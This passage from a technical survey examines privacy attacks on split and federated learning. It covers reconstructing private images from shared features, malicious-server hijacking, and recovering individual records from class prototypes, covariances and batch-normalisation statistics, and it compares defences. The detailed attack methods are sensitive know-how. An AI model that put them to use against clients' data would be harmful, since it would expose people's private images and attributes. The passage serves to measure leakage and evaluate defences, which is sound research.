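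One method searches for an image whose features match $z = f_a(x)$, the features that the client's layers compute for a private image $x$. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, give its general form, which with a squared distance is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert f_a(x') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x').$$

The attacker starts from an arbitrary image $x'$, computes its features, and adjusts every pixel slightly to bring those features closer to $z$. This can take thousands of steps per image. The term $R(x')$ penalises images that look unnatural, for instance by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

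An attacker can also restrict the search to the outputs of an image generator $G$ by adjusting its input $w$ until the features of $G(w)$ match the shared features. Every candidate then looks like a real photograph. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) does this with StyleGAN2, a generator trained without using the attacked model.

The other method trains an inverse network $g$ to turn features back into images. The attacker collects public images $x_1, \dots, x_m$, obtains their features, and minimises

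$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert g(f_a(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

After that, each private image takes one pass through $g$. *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti, 2024) uses this attack to measure leakage.

A network trained to reconstruct images from features by minimizing squared error produces blurry images. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that such a network returns roughly the mean of all images with the same features. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200 given the features, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 100, which is never right. Newer attacks therefore add a generator that produces one plausible image instead of the mean.

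### What the attacker knows about the client's layers

An attacker who holds the weights of $f_a$ can use either method. A split-learning server can get these weights from one colluding client, and the server already has them in schemes where clients upload model weights alongside features.

With query access, the attacker can feed images into $f_a$ and see the features it outputs, but not its weights. This is enough to train an inverse network. A server has this access if it also controls a client, or if the client's layers come from a public model.

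A server that sees only the features must first build a substitute for $f_a$. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, credit a 2019 paper by He and others with the first systematic study of attacks under all these conditions, including one that approximates the client's model without querying it. They conclude that the risk depends on the attacker's knowledge and on where the network is cut.

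Hoefler and colleagues found that an attacker who trained a decoder on related images reconstructed private images more accurately than one who had only the model. They cut ResNet-18 after its second group of layers and used TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. They scored each reconstruction's similarity to the original with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. The attacker with only the model reached 0.436, and the attacker with related images reached 0.559. A hundred related images were enough to beat the model-only attacker.

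### Feature-space hijacking by a malicious server

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, built the feature-space hijacking attack on the false gradients that a malicious server can send. It needs public images of the same kind as the private ones, but not the client's weights or even its architecture. The attack works as follows:

1. The server trains its own small network $p$ and a decoder $q$ on public images, so that $q(p(x))$ is close to $x$.
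2. It trains a discriminator $D$ to tell the features from $p$ apart from those the client sends.
3. It ignores the real task and sends the client the gradient of $\log(1 - D(f_a(x)))$. Following this gradient, the client changes its layers until $D$ mistakes their features for those of $p$.
4. It applies $q$ to the client's features and obtains the private images.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, clothing images, characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) and celebrity faces (CelebA), with four cutting points in the client's network. The attack took about 1,000 training steps on digits and about 3,000 on faces. A deeper cut slowed it but barely changed the final error. The U-shaped variant, in which clients keep their labels, gives no protection either, since the server can still forge the gradients sent to the client's first layers.

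The public images did not have to match the private ones closely. When the private data was a more varied face collection and the public data was CelebA, the server still recovered pictures of infants and grey-scale photographs, neither of which CelebA contains. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the public data, the error on that digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. These results show that the decoder was not merely reproducing faces or digits from its training data.

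Clients can detect hijacking because their model never learns its task. They might not notice this from the reported accuracy, which the server measures, but they can inspect the gradients they receive. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes a test of a detector that compares these gradients and stops training when they look suspicious. The detector caught the hijacking early enough that the reconstructions failed.

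### Reconstruction by a semi-honest server

Such a detector cannot detect a server that follows the protocol. UnSplit, an early attack of this kind, alternately improves its guesses of the private image and the client's weights until the guessed weights applied to the guessed image reproduce the features. The server must know the client's architecture. PCAT, from 2023, trains a substitute client using the server's own layers, but needs some labelled data for the same task.

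*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* presents FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), which needs only public images. During normal training, the server trains a substitute for $f_a$ so that its features for public images are similar in distribution to the features the client sends. A discriminator and a statistical distance between the two sets of features guide this training. Because the server can query the substitute freely, it can train an inverse network that maps its features back to images. The server then applies this network to the client's features from the last round.

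The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 5,000 public images from a similar collection. They measured SSIM and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{RMSE}},$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square pixel error. A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical error of 10% of the brightness range, and 30 decibels means about 3%.

At the shallowest of four cuts, FORA's reconstructions were close to exact copies, with an SSIM of 0.926 and a typical error of 5%. The SSIM fell to 0.830 and 0.622 at the next two cuts. At the deepest it was 0.030, with an error of 30%, and the images retained essentially nothing of the originals. PCAT, which had 5% of the private data, scored 0.853, 0.642, 0.291 and 0.121 from shallowest to deepest. UnSplit never exceeded 0.171, but its scores come from a competing method's paper and may not reflect its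 best performance. For comparison, Hoefler and colleagues got 0.145 on TinyImageNet by guessing the average image every time.

Faces were harder to reconstruct. On CelebA, FORA's SSIM at the second cut was 0.476 when the public faces came from a different collection and 0.777 when they came from CelebA's own test set, so an attacker with closely matching data learns much more.

These results weaken Gupta and Raskar's early security argument. The client's network was a MobileNet, while the server's substitute was built from VGG blocks, a different design. The server never recovered the client's weights, but an approximate decoder was enough for the attack. FORA also uses neither labels nor the server's own layers, so keeping labels on the client does not affect it.

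### Inverting large pretrained networks

FORA was tested on small networks and small images. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks networks that companies deploy, using photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes. Its attack, FIA-Flow, assumes query access. In the first stage, a network maps the features to the compressed code of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. In the second, a network adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 moves this code in one step towards the codes of real photographs. The autoencoder then turns the result into an image.

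After training on 4,096 pairs of images and features, FIA-Flow reconstructed images from an early layer of ResNet-50 at 30.0 decibels, an error of about 3%. The best competing method reached 27.9 decibels on that layer, even though it had access to the model's weights and optimised each image separately. FIA-Flow reached 27.3 decibels on an early layer of Swin Transformer, and 20.1 to 20.9 on later layers of AlexNet, YOLO11 (an object detector) and DINOv2 (a model trained without labels).

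The attack needs few training pairs. At the last group of layers in ResNet-50, Ren and colleagues reduced the training set from 4,096 images to 128. PSNR fell only from 20.3 to 19.0 decibels, and the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the right class fell from 36.8% to 27.7%. The pretrained generator supplies general knowledge of photographs, which is much of what the attacker needs.

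In November 2026, Perera and colleagues improved on this by giving the generator the features throughout the process instead of only at the start. Their method also estimates how uncertain each part of the image is, and starts from a random draw with that much spread. They inverted five newer networks, including ConvNeXt, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on 512-by-512-pixel photographs, using 68,410 training pairs. PSNR was only 20.2 to 21.8 decibels, slightly below what FIA-Flow achieved in one step. But the reconstructions were closer to the originals on LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of another trained network and tracks human judgement better than pixel error does. On ConvNeXt, the LPIPS distance was 0.171 for their method and 0.201 for FIA-Flow.

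### Depth, feature size and pooling

Ren and colleagues' tests on the four groups of layers in ResNet-50 show how leakage changes with depth. The second column below compares the number of features with the number of values in the image, based on the network's standard design.

| Layers on the client | Features per image value | PSNR (decibels) | Reconstructions classified correctly | Same main object, according to a language model |
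|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5.3 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Groups 1–2 | 2.7 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Groups 1–3 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Groups 1–4 | 0.67 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The reconstructions are good as long as the features outnumber the image values, and much worse otherwise. After the first two groups, they are close to exact copies. After three, they keep most fine detail. After all four, the typical error is nearly 10% and the reconstruction often shows the wrong object, so the attacker recovers a rough profile of the picture and some semantic information.

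However, the number of features is only part of the explanation. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and describe each with a vector called a token. The common ViT-B/16 has 196 tokens of 768 numbers in every block. That makes 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) nevertheless found that depth could make a large difference to reconstruction quality, depending on how the network had learned. Reconstructions deteriorated in the later blocks of a ViT-B/16 trained to classify, but their quality stayed nearly constant when the same architecture had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

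This makes sense because a classifier can discard details that don't help it name the object, while a network that fills in images must keep them. Training that makes a network robust to tiny, malicious changes in its input may also increase leakage. *MAUI* (2025) reports that features from such networks correspond almost one-to-one to images, and that this lets its attack find the right image.

Pooling can reduce the count much further. ResNet-50 ends by averaging each of its 2,048 channels over all positions, which leaves about one number for every 74 in the image. The reconstruction scores above do not cover such vectors. Perera and colleagues state that their method assumes each position in the features describes the corresponding part of the image. Pooling removes this spatial layout, though experiments by Islam and colleagues showed that the channels may still encode some information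 about position.

Shuffling features to remove their layout is a much weaker defense. Leggio and colleagues tested clients that send a transformer's tokens in random order. An ordinary inverse network failed on the shuffled tokens, with average SSIM falling from 0.700 to 0.246. But each token still carries traces of its original position in the image, because transformers add position information at the input. Leggio and colleagues trained a second network to predict each token's position, put the tokens back in order, and recovered images about as good as those recovered without shuffling.

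### Recovered detail and invented detail

A generator can produce a sharp face from features that determine only a blurred one. In FIA-Flow's results on the last layers of ResNet-50, the generator raised the share of images that a classifier recognised from 4.4% to 36.8%, but it did not bring the pixels any closer to the originals (PSNR was 20.36 decibels before and 20.31 after). The correct class must have come from the features, but much of the texture probably did not.

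Image quality scores that don't compare a reconstruction with the original are therefore poor evidence of leakage. FeatInv, one of the methods Perera and colleagues tested, got the best such score on every network, but its LPIPS distance from the originals was roughly double that of their own method.

A common check is to pass the reconstruction through the client's layers again and compare its features with those of the original. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but different images can also have nearly the same features. *MAUI* describes a test in which an optimiser altered three unrelated photographs until their features nearly matched those of a target image, reducing the distance from about $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-4}$. The altered photographs still looked natural and still showed something different from the target. The check is more informative for Perera and colleagues' method,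 which never adjusts an image to match the features. Even then, the distances are hard to compare across networks. The distance was 0.591 for Swin and 0.052 for ConvNeXt, although the images recovered from Swin were slightly closer to the originals on LPIPS.

Other tests measure whether an independent model recognizes the same content in the original and the reconstruction. Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on ImageNet and applied it to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An object detector's results on the reconstructions and the originals agreed for 69.0% of objects at the looser of two matching thresholds. Perera and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified 79% to 81% of reconstructions the same way as the originals. These tests show that the reconstructions preserve objects and their rough positions, but not whether details such as the pattern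 on a shirt or the text on a sign match the original.

Drawing several images from the same features could help with that, because details that change from one draw to the next are not in the features. Perera and colleagues drew five images per record but report averages over the draws, not how much the draws differed.

For faces, the most convincing test is whether a reconstruction identifies the person. Hoefler and colleagues compared each reconstruction with a gallery that held one other photograph of every person, and checked whether the right person ranked first. A plausible but invented face would fail this test. They report success far above chance even when fine visual detail was lost, so a poor-looking reconstruction can still reveal who is in it.

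### Inferring attributes

An attacker who wants only one fact about a record, such as a patient's sex, can train a classifier on the features of public images labelled with that attribute, without reconstructing the private image. Pasquini and colleagues adapted their hijacking attack to do this by replacing the decoder with a linear classifier. On two face datasets, the server inferred the recorded gender of the people in private images with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction took.

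The server in that experiment steered the client's layers towards features that separate men from women. This shows what a malicious server can extract, but not how much information about gender a client's features would contain if the server were honestly training for another task.

Perera and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of an unmodified ConvNeXt, which had been trained only to classify images. A separate model found the outlines of objects in these reconstructions with 65.9% average precision, measured against its own output on the originals. The features therefore retained outlines even though classification doesn't call for them. Perera and colleagues present this as useful because a server could add new analyses without asking the client for anything more, but a client who agreed to only one analysis might object.

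### Defences and what they cost

The table gives the accuracy of the client and server's shared model and the quality of the reconstructions, before and after each defence. The experiments use different data, networks and attacks, so results can be meaningfully compared only within one source.

| Defence | Source | Model accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training features to be less correlated with the input | *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% → 69.7% | SSIM 0.83 → 0.56 |
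| Strong noise on the features | *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% → 70.6% | SSIM 0.83 → 0.39 |
| Noise on the gradients, $\epsilon = 10$ | *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, CIFAR-10 | 69.7% → 61.9% | SSIM 0.82 → 0.62 |
| Removing channels (DISCO) | Perera and colleagues, ConvNeXt | 86.4% → 84.4% | PSNR 20.8 → 18.7 |
| Heavy JPEG compression of the features | Perera and colleagues, ConvNeXt | 86.4% → 85.6% | PSNR 20.8 → 16.8 |
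| Sending only the largest 5% of features | Hoefler and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 53.1% → 52.2% | SSIM 0.56 → 0.44 |

Adding noise to the features worked best in the CIFAR-10 tests, and smaller amounts slightly improved accuracy. But in split learning, a client sends features for the same record on every pass through its data. If it adds fresh noise each time, a server that can match the messages for each record could average them, reducing the noise tenfold over 100 passes. Changes in the client's layers make this harder, but the layers change little towards the end of training.

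Adding noise to the gradients reduced accuracy the most and gave the least protection. This noise limits what the trained weights reveal about a record, but the client still computes features from the exact record, so $\epsilon$ does not bound what the features reveal.

Pham and colleagues added noise to the features themselves. On MNIST, with a cut after the first pooling layer and $\epsilon = 2$, accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73%, a large drop on a task that simple models solve almost perfectly. When only one client in five added noise, that client's accuracy was even lower, at 66.3%, because the server's layers adapted mostly to clean features. Training the server on noised copies of those features as well raised the client's accuracy to 72.8%.

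Even this noise may give a weaker guarantee than its stated $\epsilon$. In their tests of different layers, Pham and colleagues limited each feature to between 0 and 1 and took the sensitivity to be 1, which is correct for a single feature. But if 1,000 features can each change by 1, the whole message can change by $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, and would need about 32 times as much noise for the same $\epsilon$.

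A deeper cut increases computing time on the client instead of reducing accuracy. It also makes noise more effective. Pham and colleagues found that, for a similar loss of accuracy, noise in the second group of layers made reconstructions about twice as dissimilar from the originals as noise in the first group did. But depth gave almost no protection against hijacking, or for the transformer that had learned to fill in images. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that depth alone does not reliably guarantee privacy.

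JPEG-style compression of the features degraded reconstructions more than DISCO, a method designed for privacy, and reduced accuracy less. Perera and colleagues trained their attack on the compressed features, so the degradation is not just a result of the attack being unfamiliar with them. At 16.8 decibels, the typical error was still only 14%.

Sending only the largest features protected private data much less than the reduction in message size would suggest. Hoefler and colleagues tested the positions of these features, meaning which features were among the largest 5%, separately from their values. The positions alone gave an SSIM of 0.428, compared with 0.435 for positions and values together. By their formula, the positions take about 0.29 bits per feature and the full set takes 16, so a message more than fifty times smaller still allowed most of the reconstruction.

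Clients can also train their layers to resist inversion. Training for low correlation between features and inputs gives some protection against a passive server, as the table shows. Pasquini and colleagues found the same defence ineffective against hijacking, where the server's gradients pull the layers back towards invertible features. Leggio and colleagues removed the position information from a transformer's input and retrained the client's blocks to work without it. With shuffled tokens and a cut after the eighth block, the attacker's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.355, and the model's accuracy was 81.3%. Also training the blocks to defeat a network that predicts token positions lowered SSIM to 0.211, but accuracy fell to 68.4%. For the transformer that had learned to fill in images, the same addition lowered SSIM from 0.501 to 0.377 and reduced accuracy by only one percentage point.

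The measured strength of such a defence depends on the attackers its designers try. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which trains features to resist reconstruction, retrains the attacker on the protected features and varies its size, training time and settings. The attacker stopped improving after 3,000 to 4,000 steps, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the attacker was close to the best possible. However, a plateau shows only that one type of attacker has reached its limit. When Hoefler and colleagues sent only the positions of the largest features, an attacker that had the model and optimised each image reached an SSIM of 0.059, worse than guessing the average image, while a decoder trained on related images reached 0.428 from the same message.

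## Attack experiments on shared means, prototypes and batch-normalisation statistics

Clients can send a summary of many records' features instead of each record's features. Attacks that rebuild an image from one record's features have mostly failed on such summaries. But most experiments tried only one kind of attack, and averaging protects records much less when a client holds only two or three records of a class.

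### What clients send in CCVR, FedProto and FedImpro

| Scheme | Statistics for each class | Layer | When clients send them | Do weights travel too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVR | Mean and full covariance | Just before the classifier | Once, after training | Yes |
| FedProto | Mean (the prototype) | Just before the classifier | Every round | No |
| FedImpro | Running mean and variance of each feature | Middle of the network | Every round | Yes |

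The CCVR statistics describe features, although Tang and colleagues call them "logits statistics".

*FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021) proposed sending only prototypes, which lets clients use networks of different designs. In each round, the server averages the clients' prototypes for each class and sends back these global prototypes. Each client then trains its network to classify its own records while keeping its prototypes close to the global ones. On MNIST, a prototype has 50 numbers, compared with the network's 21,500 weights.

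Tan and colleagues argue that averaging is "an irreversible process" and that attackers cannot reconstruct data without access to the clients' models. The first argument fails when a client has only one record of a class, because the mean is then that record's feature vector. The second is doubtful when clients start from a public model, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where every client started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the early rounds, a server could use that public network to approximate a client's model.

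FedImpro clients share statistics from the middle of the network so that they can all train its upper layers on similar features. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed classes, splitting ResNet-18 at the ninth convolution layer raised accuracy to 88.45%, from 83.65% for federated averaging. Splitting it at the 17th gave only 84.08%, so clients would lose most of the benefit by sharing deeper features, which usually reveal less about the image.

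### Inverting single features and means

Tang and colleagues tested FedImpro with an attack that adjusts an image until its features match a target. They first used the features of each private image as the target, and the attack recovered the images. They then used the mean features of all the images, with different amounts of noise, and the attack recovered no images. They published example pictures but no similarity scores.

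The FedImpro paper concludes that its method protects the original data, but in discussing broader impact, the researchers write that they "do not deeply investigate" how sharing features or their statistics threatens private data. They also expect features from lower layers to carry higher risks.

A separate experiment measured how noise affects accuracy, which was 88.45% without noise. Across six noise levels from 0.001 to 0.5, accuracy never fell below 88.07%, and at the highest level it was 88.3%. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs without noise, which was 0.43 percentage points. Noise at these levels therefore has almost no effect on accuracy, but the experiment does not show how well it protects privacy. A noise level of 0.5 could be much larger than the statistics or barely change them, depending on how large the features are. It is also unclear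 who adds the noise. In one formula, the server adds it after receiving the clients' statistics, which would give no protection against the server. Elsewhere, Tang and colleagues describe clients adding it before sending anything.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test for CCVR, using ImageNet photographs and a pretrained ResNet-50. The image they recovered from a single record's features resembled the original, and its category was generally recognisable. When they inverted the mean of three records' features, it was hard to make out any object in the resulting image. A mean of only three records is a harder test for the defence than a mean over a whole dataset, but the evidence again consists of example pictures.

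*Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) describes a stronger attack. Clients in this scheme fit a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped clusters, to their features and send its parameters. The attacker is another client who has images of the same kind, can query the feature extractor, and trains a generative model on pairs of features and images. This model reproduced private images with high fidelity from their raw features, but its output did not resemble the real training data when it received features sampled from the mixtures.

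*Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) reports a similar result. The attacker drew one artificial feature vector from a client's statistics and searched for an image that matched it, but recovered only shapeless noise.

### Why these attacks fail, and what else an attacker could try

A vector drawn at random from a distribution does not belong to any record, so even a perfect inversion of it would not produce a private image. The same is true of a mean over several records. If an attacker searches for one image whose features equal the mean and fails, that is weak evidence that the mean is safe, because the client never had such an image.

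An attacker could instead search for $M$ images at once:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_M}\left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_a(x_i) - \mu \right\rVert^2.$$

The private images are one solution of this problem. For large $M$ there are so many other solutions that the attacker would probably not find the private images, but for two or three records a good image generator might rule out many of the others. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tried this.

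A mean can also reveal facts about a group without any reconstruction. Suppose an attacker has a linear classifier that gives women's features a score of about 1 and men's a score of about −1. Applying the classifier to the mean gives exactly the average score of the client's records. An average of 0.4 would suggest that 70% of the records show women.

Membership inference suits prototypes better than image reconstruction does, because the attacker already has the record and only has to decide whether the client trained on it. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such an attack on FedProto. The attack measures the distance between a record's features and the class prototype, and classifies records close to the prototype as training data. It can be wrong because a typical record from elsewhere may be closer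 to the prototype than an unusual record that the client did train on.

*PROTEAN* (2025) tested its scheme for detecting network intrusions against an attacker who had both a participant's model and its prototypes. The attacker recovered a typical traffic profile for each class of network attack, but no individual records. In the order of harms given earlier, this is a class average, and for network traffic it may be harmless.

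Sharing a class prototype is risky when the class is a single person. *FedHide* (Park and Yun, 2024) considers clients that each hold data from one class, such as a phone that learns to recognise its owner's face or voice. The average of the owner's features is then close to a biometric template. Averaging more recordings (a larger $M$) makes the template more accurate and so increases the risk. In FedHide, clients instead send a mixture of the true prototype and its nearest neighbours.

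### A test in which inversion failed on single records too

*Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports similarity scores for this kind of inversion. In its scheme, FKPL, each image passes through four small networks that together produce 2,048 features. Clients send class prototypes to the server, which averages them within groups of similar clients and returns the averages as group prototypes. Each client then blends every record's features with the group prototypes for that record's class and uploads the blends, called virtual features.

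The attacker had the networks and adjusted a 32-by-32-pixel image over 800 steps to match each target. The Office-Caltech-10 dataset contains photographs of objects such as those found in offices, and the PACS dataset mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Target of the attack | Office-Caltech-10: PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | PACS: PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of one record | 8.43 | 0.207 | 9.13 | 0.235 |
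| One client's prototype | 9.52 | 0.209 | 9.00 | 0.229 |
| Group prototype | 9.19 | 0.197 | 10.07 | 0.249 |
| Virtual feature | 6.92 | 0.169 | 7.58 | 0.217 |

All of these reconstructions are poor. A PSNR of 8.43 decibels means a typical error of 38% of the brightness range. If an image's pixels were spread evenly between black and white, a plain grey rectangle would have an error of only 29%. The attack failed even on the features of single records, so its failure on prototypes is not evidence that averaging helped. The tests of CCVR and FedImpro are more informative about averaging, because the same attack worked on single records there.

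Virtual features have the lowest scores, but the server can remove the blending by arithmetic. A client computes each virtual feature as

$$g = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,s,$$

where $r$ is the record's feature vector, $s$ a group prototype and $\alpha$ a random number between 0.2 and 0.5 on Office-Caltech-10. The server knows $g$ and $s$, so it knows that $r$ lies on the straight line from $s$ through $g$. The client also uploads blends of the same record with the other groups' prototypes. Each gives another line through $r$, and the lines cross there.

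For example, suppose a record has two features, $r = (4, 6)$, and the prototypes are at $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for the first prototype and $0.2$ for the second, the client sends $(2, 3)$ and $(5.2, 4.8)$. The line from $(0, 0)$ through $(2, 3)$ meets the line from $(10, 0)$ through $(5.2, 4.8)$ at $(4, 6)$, which is the original record. With 2,048 features, lines from different records almost never meet, so the server can also work out which blends come from the same record and recover the features of every record.

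Wu and colleagues point out that a client can remove its own prototype from the group average. If only one other client in the group holds the class, the result is exactly that client's prototype.

### Classes with one, two or three records

Small classes are common when data are unevenly distributed. In one setting, Luo and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with a formula that gives most of each class to a few clients. Under that formula, about five of the 100 combinations of client and class would contain only one or two records.

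A CCVR or FedProto client with only one record sends that record's exact feature vector, so every attack on single feature vectors applies. Luo and colleagues note the one-record case in a derivation but do not discuss it as a privacy problem.

With two records, the mean alone hides the individual vectors, but CCVR clients also send the covariance. For feature vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ it is

$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1 - z_2)(z_1 - z_2)^{T},$$

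from which the server can calculate the difference between them. Suppose the vectors are $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$. The client sends the mean $(3, 3)$ and a covariance with 2 and 8 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere. The diagonal shows that the vectors differ by 2 in the first feature and 4 in the second. The minus sign shows that the vector with the larger first feature has the smaller second one. Half of each difference on either side of the mean gives $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$ again.

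With three records, the mean and covariance fix an ellipse on which all three vectors lie, leaving only one angle unknown. A server could try a hundred or so angles, invert the resulting vectors and keep those that give natural images. The final features of ResNet-50 are never negative, which would rule out many angles immediately. Luo and colleagues' test with three records inverted only the mean and did not use the covariance, which makes small classes easy to attack.

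The number of unknown angles is $(N-1)(N-2)/2$ for $N$ records, if there are more features than records and the features vary independently. Ten records leave 36 unknowns and a hundred leave 4,851, so the protection grows quickly with the number of records. Clients can avoid the problem by sending nothing for small classes, though other clients may need data for these classes most.

FedImpro clients send a variance for each feature but no covariances. For two records, the exact mean and variance would reveal both values of every feature, but not which value belongs to which record. With hundreds of features, there are far too many combinations to try one by one. FedImpro's running averages also blur these values. But if a class is rare, many of the batches that contain it will contain only one record of it, and the running averages give the latest batches the most weight.

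### Counts of records in each class

Luo and colleagues' algorithm for CCVR shows clients sending only means and covariances. But the server weights each client by its number of records in the class when combining them, so clients must send these counts too. Tan and colleagues' formula for global prototypes also uses the counts. In FedCGS, clients upload them along with sums of features, and *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2025), which presents the scheme, warns that this could leak label information.

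A covariance matrix can reveal how many records it was computed from, even if the client withholds that count. The covariance of $N$ records usually has rank $N-1$, where rank is the number of independent directions in the matrix. In Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the 256 features are all combinations of 84 numbers from the previous layer, so the rank would reveal the exact count only for classes of up to about 84 records.

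Tang and colleagues say one advantage of FedImpro is that clients need not share counts, and *FedeCouple* (2025) says the same of its own scheme. But clients in FedImpro also send weights, from which a server can estimate what they hold. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) describes a test with 120 simulated clients, each with 300 pictures of one to four kinds of traffic sign. From the squared change in each weight during training, the attack identified a client's most common sign in 50% to 84% of cases. The datasets have 43 and 62 kinds of sign, so random guesses would be right about 2% of the time. The attacker needed example updates from other clients whose most common sign was known, but a server could produce these by simulating clients on public data.

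*Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an attack that estimates how many records of each class a group of clients holds in total. The attacker computes the typical gradient of each class from public data, then looks for the combination of classes that best explains the clients' combined update. The attack sometimes greatly overestimated a class's count because a few private records that the model had confidently misclassified dominated the gradient. Estimates from weights are thus rougher than the exact counts that CCVR clients send.

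Secure aggregation would hide each client's counts from the server without reducing accuracy, because CCVR and FedCGS need only totals over all clients: the number of records, the sum of their features and the sum of the features' products.

### Images made from batch-normalisation statistics

Batch-normalisation statistics are also means and variances, but they mix all classes. DeepInversion, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses them to make artificial images from a trained network without any of its training data. *Co-Dream* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, whose objective combines a classification loss, the distance from the stored statistics at each layer, and a penalty on unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The first two are the terms of the Fed-ZDAC objective given earlier.

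The method adjusts a batch of random noise over about 2,000 steps. Using the classification loss alone could produce meaningless patterns that happen to get a high score, so the statistics term pulls colours and textures towards those of the real data.

Fed-ZDAC clients work from the global model, so their images match statistics averaged over all clients. In Fed-ZDAS, the server matches the statistics of one client's model, so the images reflect that client's data. If the client holds only one class, the statistics describe only that class.

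The objective compares statistics of whole batches, so it does not match any single image to a private record. Brightness levels of 10, 10, 30 and 30 have almost the same mean and spread as 6, 20, 20 and 34, although the two sets share no values. The images therefore tend to show what a class looks like in general. A class with a single record may be an exception, because everything the model has learned about that class may come from that record.

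Singh and colleagues say that the images in their scheme do not resemble real ones. Their clients jointly adjust a batch of noise with a similar objective and then train on the result. Four clients with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each reached 46.4% accuracy when training alone and 69.5% with the shared images, slightly more than the 67.2% from federated averaging. An image can therefore carry a lot of information about the classes without resembling anything in the private data, which makes its appearance a poor test of what it reveals.

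For single records, membership inference is a better test. Singh and colleagues ran LiRA, a strong membership inference attack, and report that their scheme resisted it better than the methods they compared it with. They also argue that the shared images are at least as private as the models, because clients compute the images from the models. This is correct if the computation uses no other private data, but it is a weak assurance because model weights can reveal a lot.

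### Batch statistics as an aid to gradient inversion

An attacker who also has a client's weight update can look for images that reproduce it, which is called gradient inversion. The stored statistics help in two ways. First, they let the attacker compute gradients correctly. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 5 becomes 1, but an attacker who assumes outdated values of 2 and 1 gets 3. The error carries into every later layer, so even the true private image would not reproduce the client's update.

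The statistics also give the attacker a second target. Hatamizadeh and colleagues search for images $\hat x$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}(\hat x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}}(\hat x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(\hat x).$$

The first term is the mismatch between the images' gradients and the client's update. The second is the distance between the images' statistics and the client's at each layer, as in DeepInversion. The third penalises unnatural images. The attacker first updates its copy of the model with the client's message and estimates the client's new running statistics, then adjusts both the images and their labels.

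Earlier attacks relied on the statistics staying fixed while the client trains. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found these attacks impractical when clients update the statistics, as they normally do in training. Their attack worked in that setting, but only against a client with very little data. Sending updated statistics can therefore allow an attack that would otherwise fail.

The attack on chest X-rays also started from an X-ray instead of random noise, so a realistic X-ray in the output is not by itself evidence of leakage.

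Feature means appear to help gradient inversion in the same way. *FedeCouple* reports that a server reconstructed data more easily when clients uploaded class means along with their gradients. The paper names FedProto as an example, but in Tan and colleagues' version clients send only prototypes. The result applies more directly to schemes such as CCVR and FedImpro, in which the server gets both weights and feature statistics.

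## Attack experiments on shared logits

FedMD clients send their models' scores for public images that the server already has, rather than features or statistics of their private records. Private records affect these scores only through training, so an attacker has to work backwards from changes in the model. Researchers have tried to recover a picture of a private class, copy a client's model, and find out which labels and records a client trained on.

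### Training and scoring in FedMD

In each round, FedMD clients send raw logits for 5,000 public images that the server picks at random, train towards the averaged logits (the consensus), and then train for a few more passes on their private data. They also train on their private data before the first exchange, so they always send logits right after private training, when the private data is likely to influence the model most.

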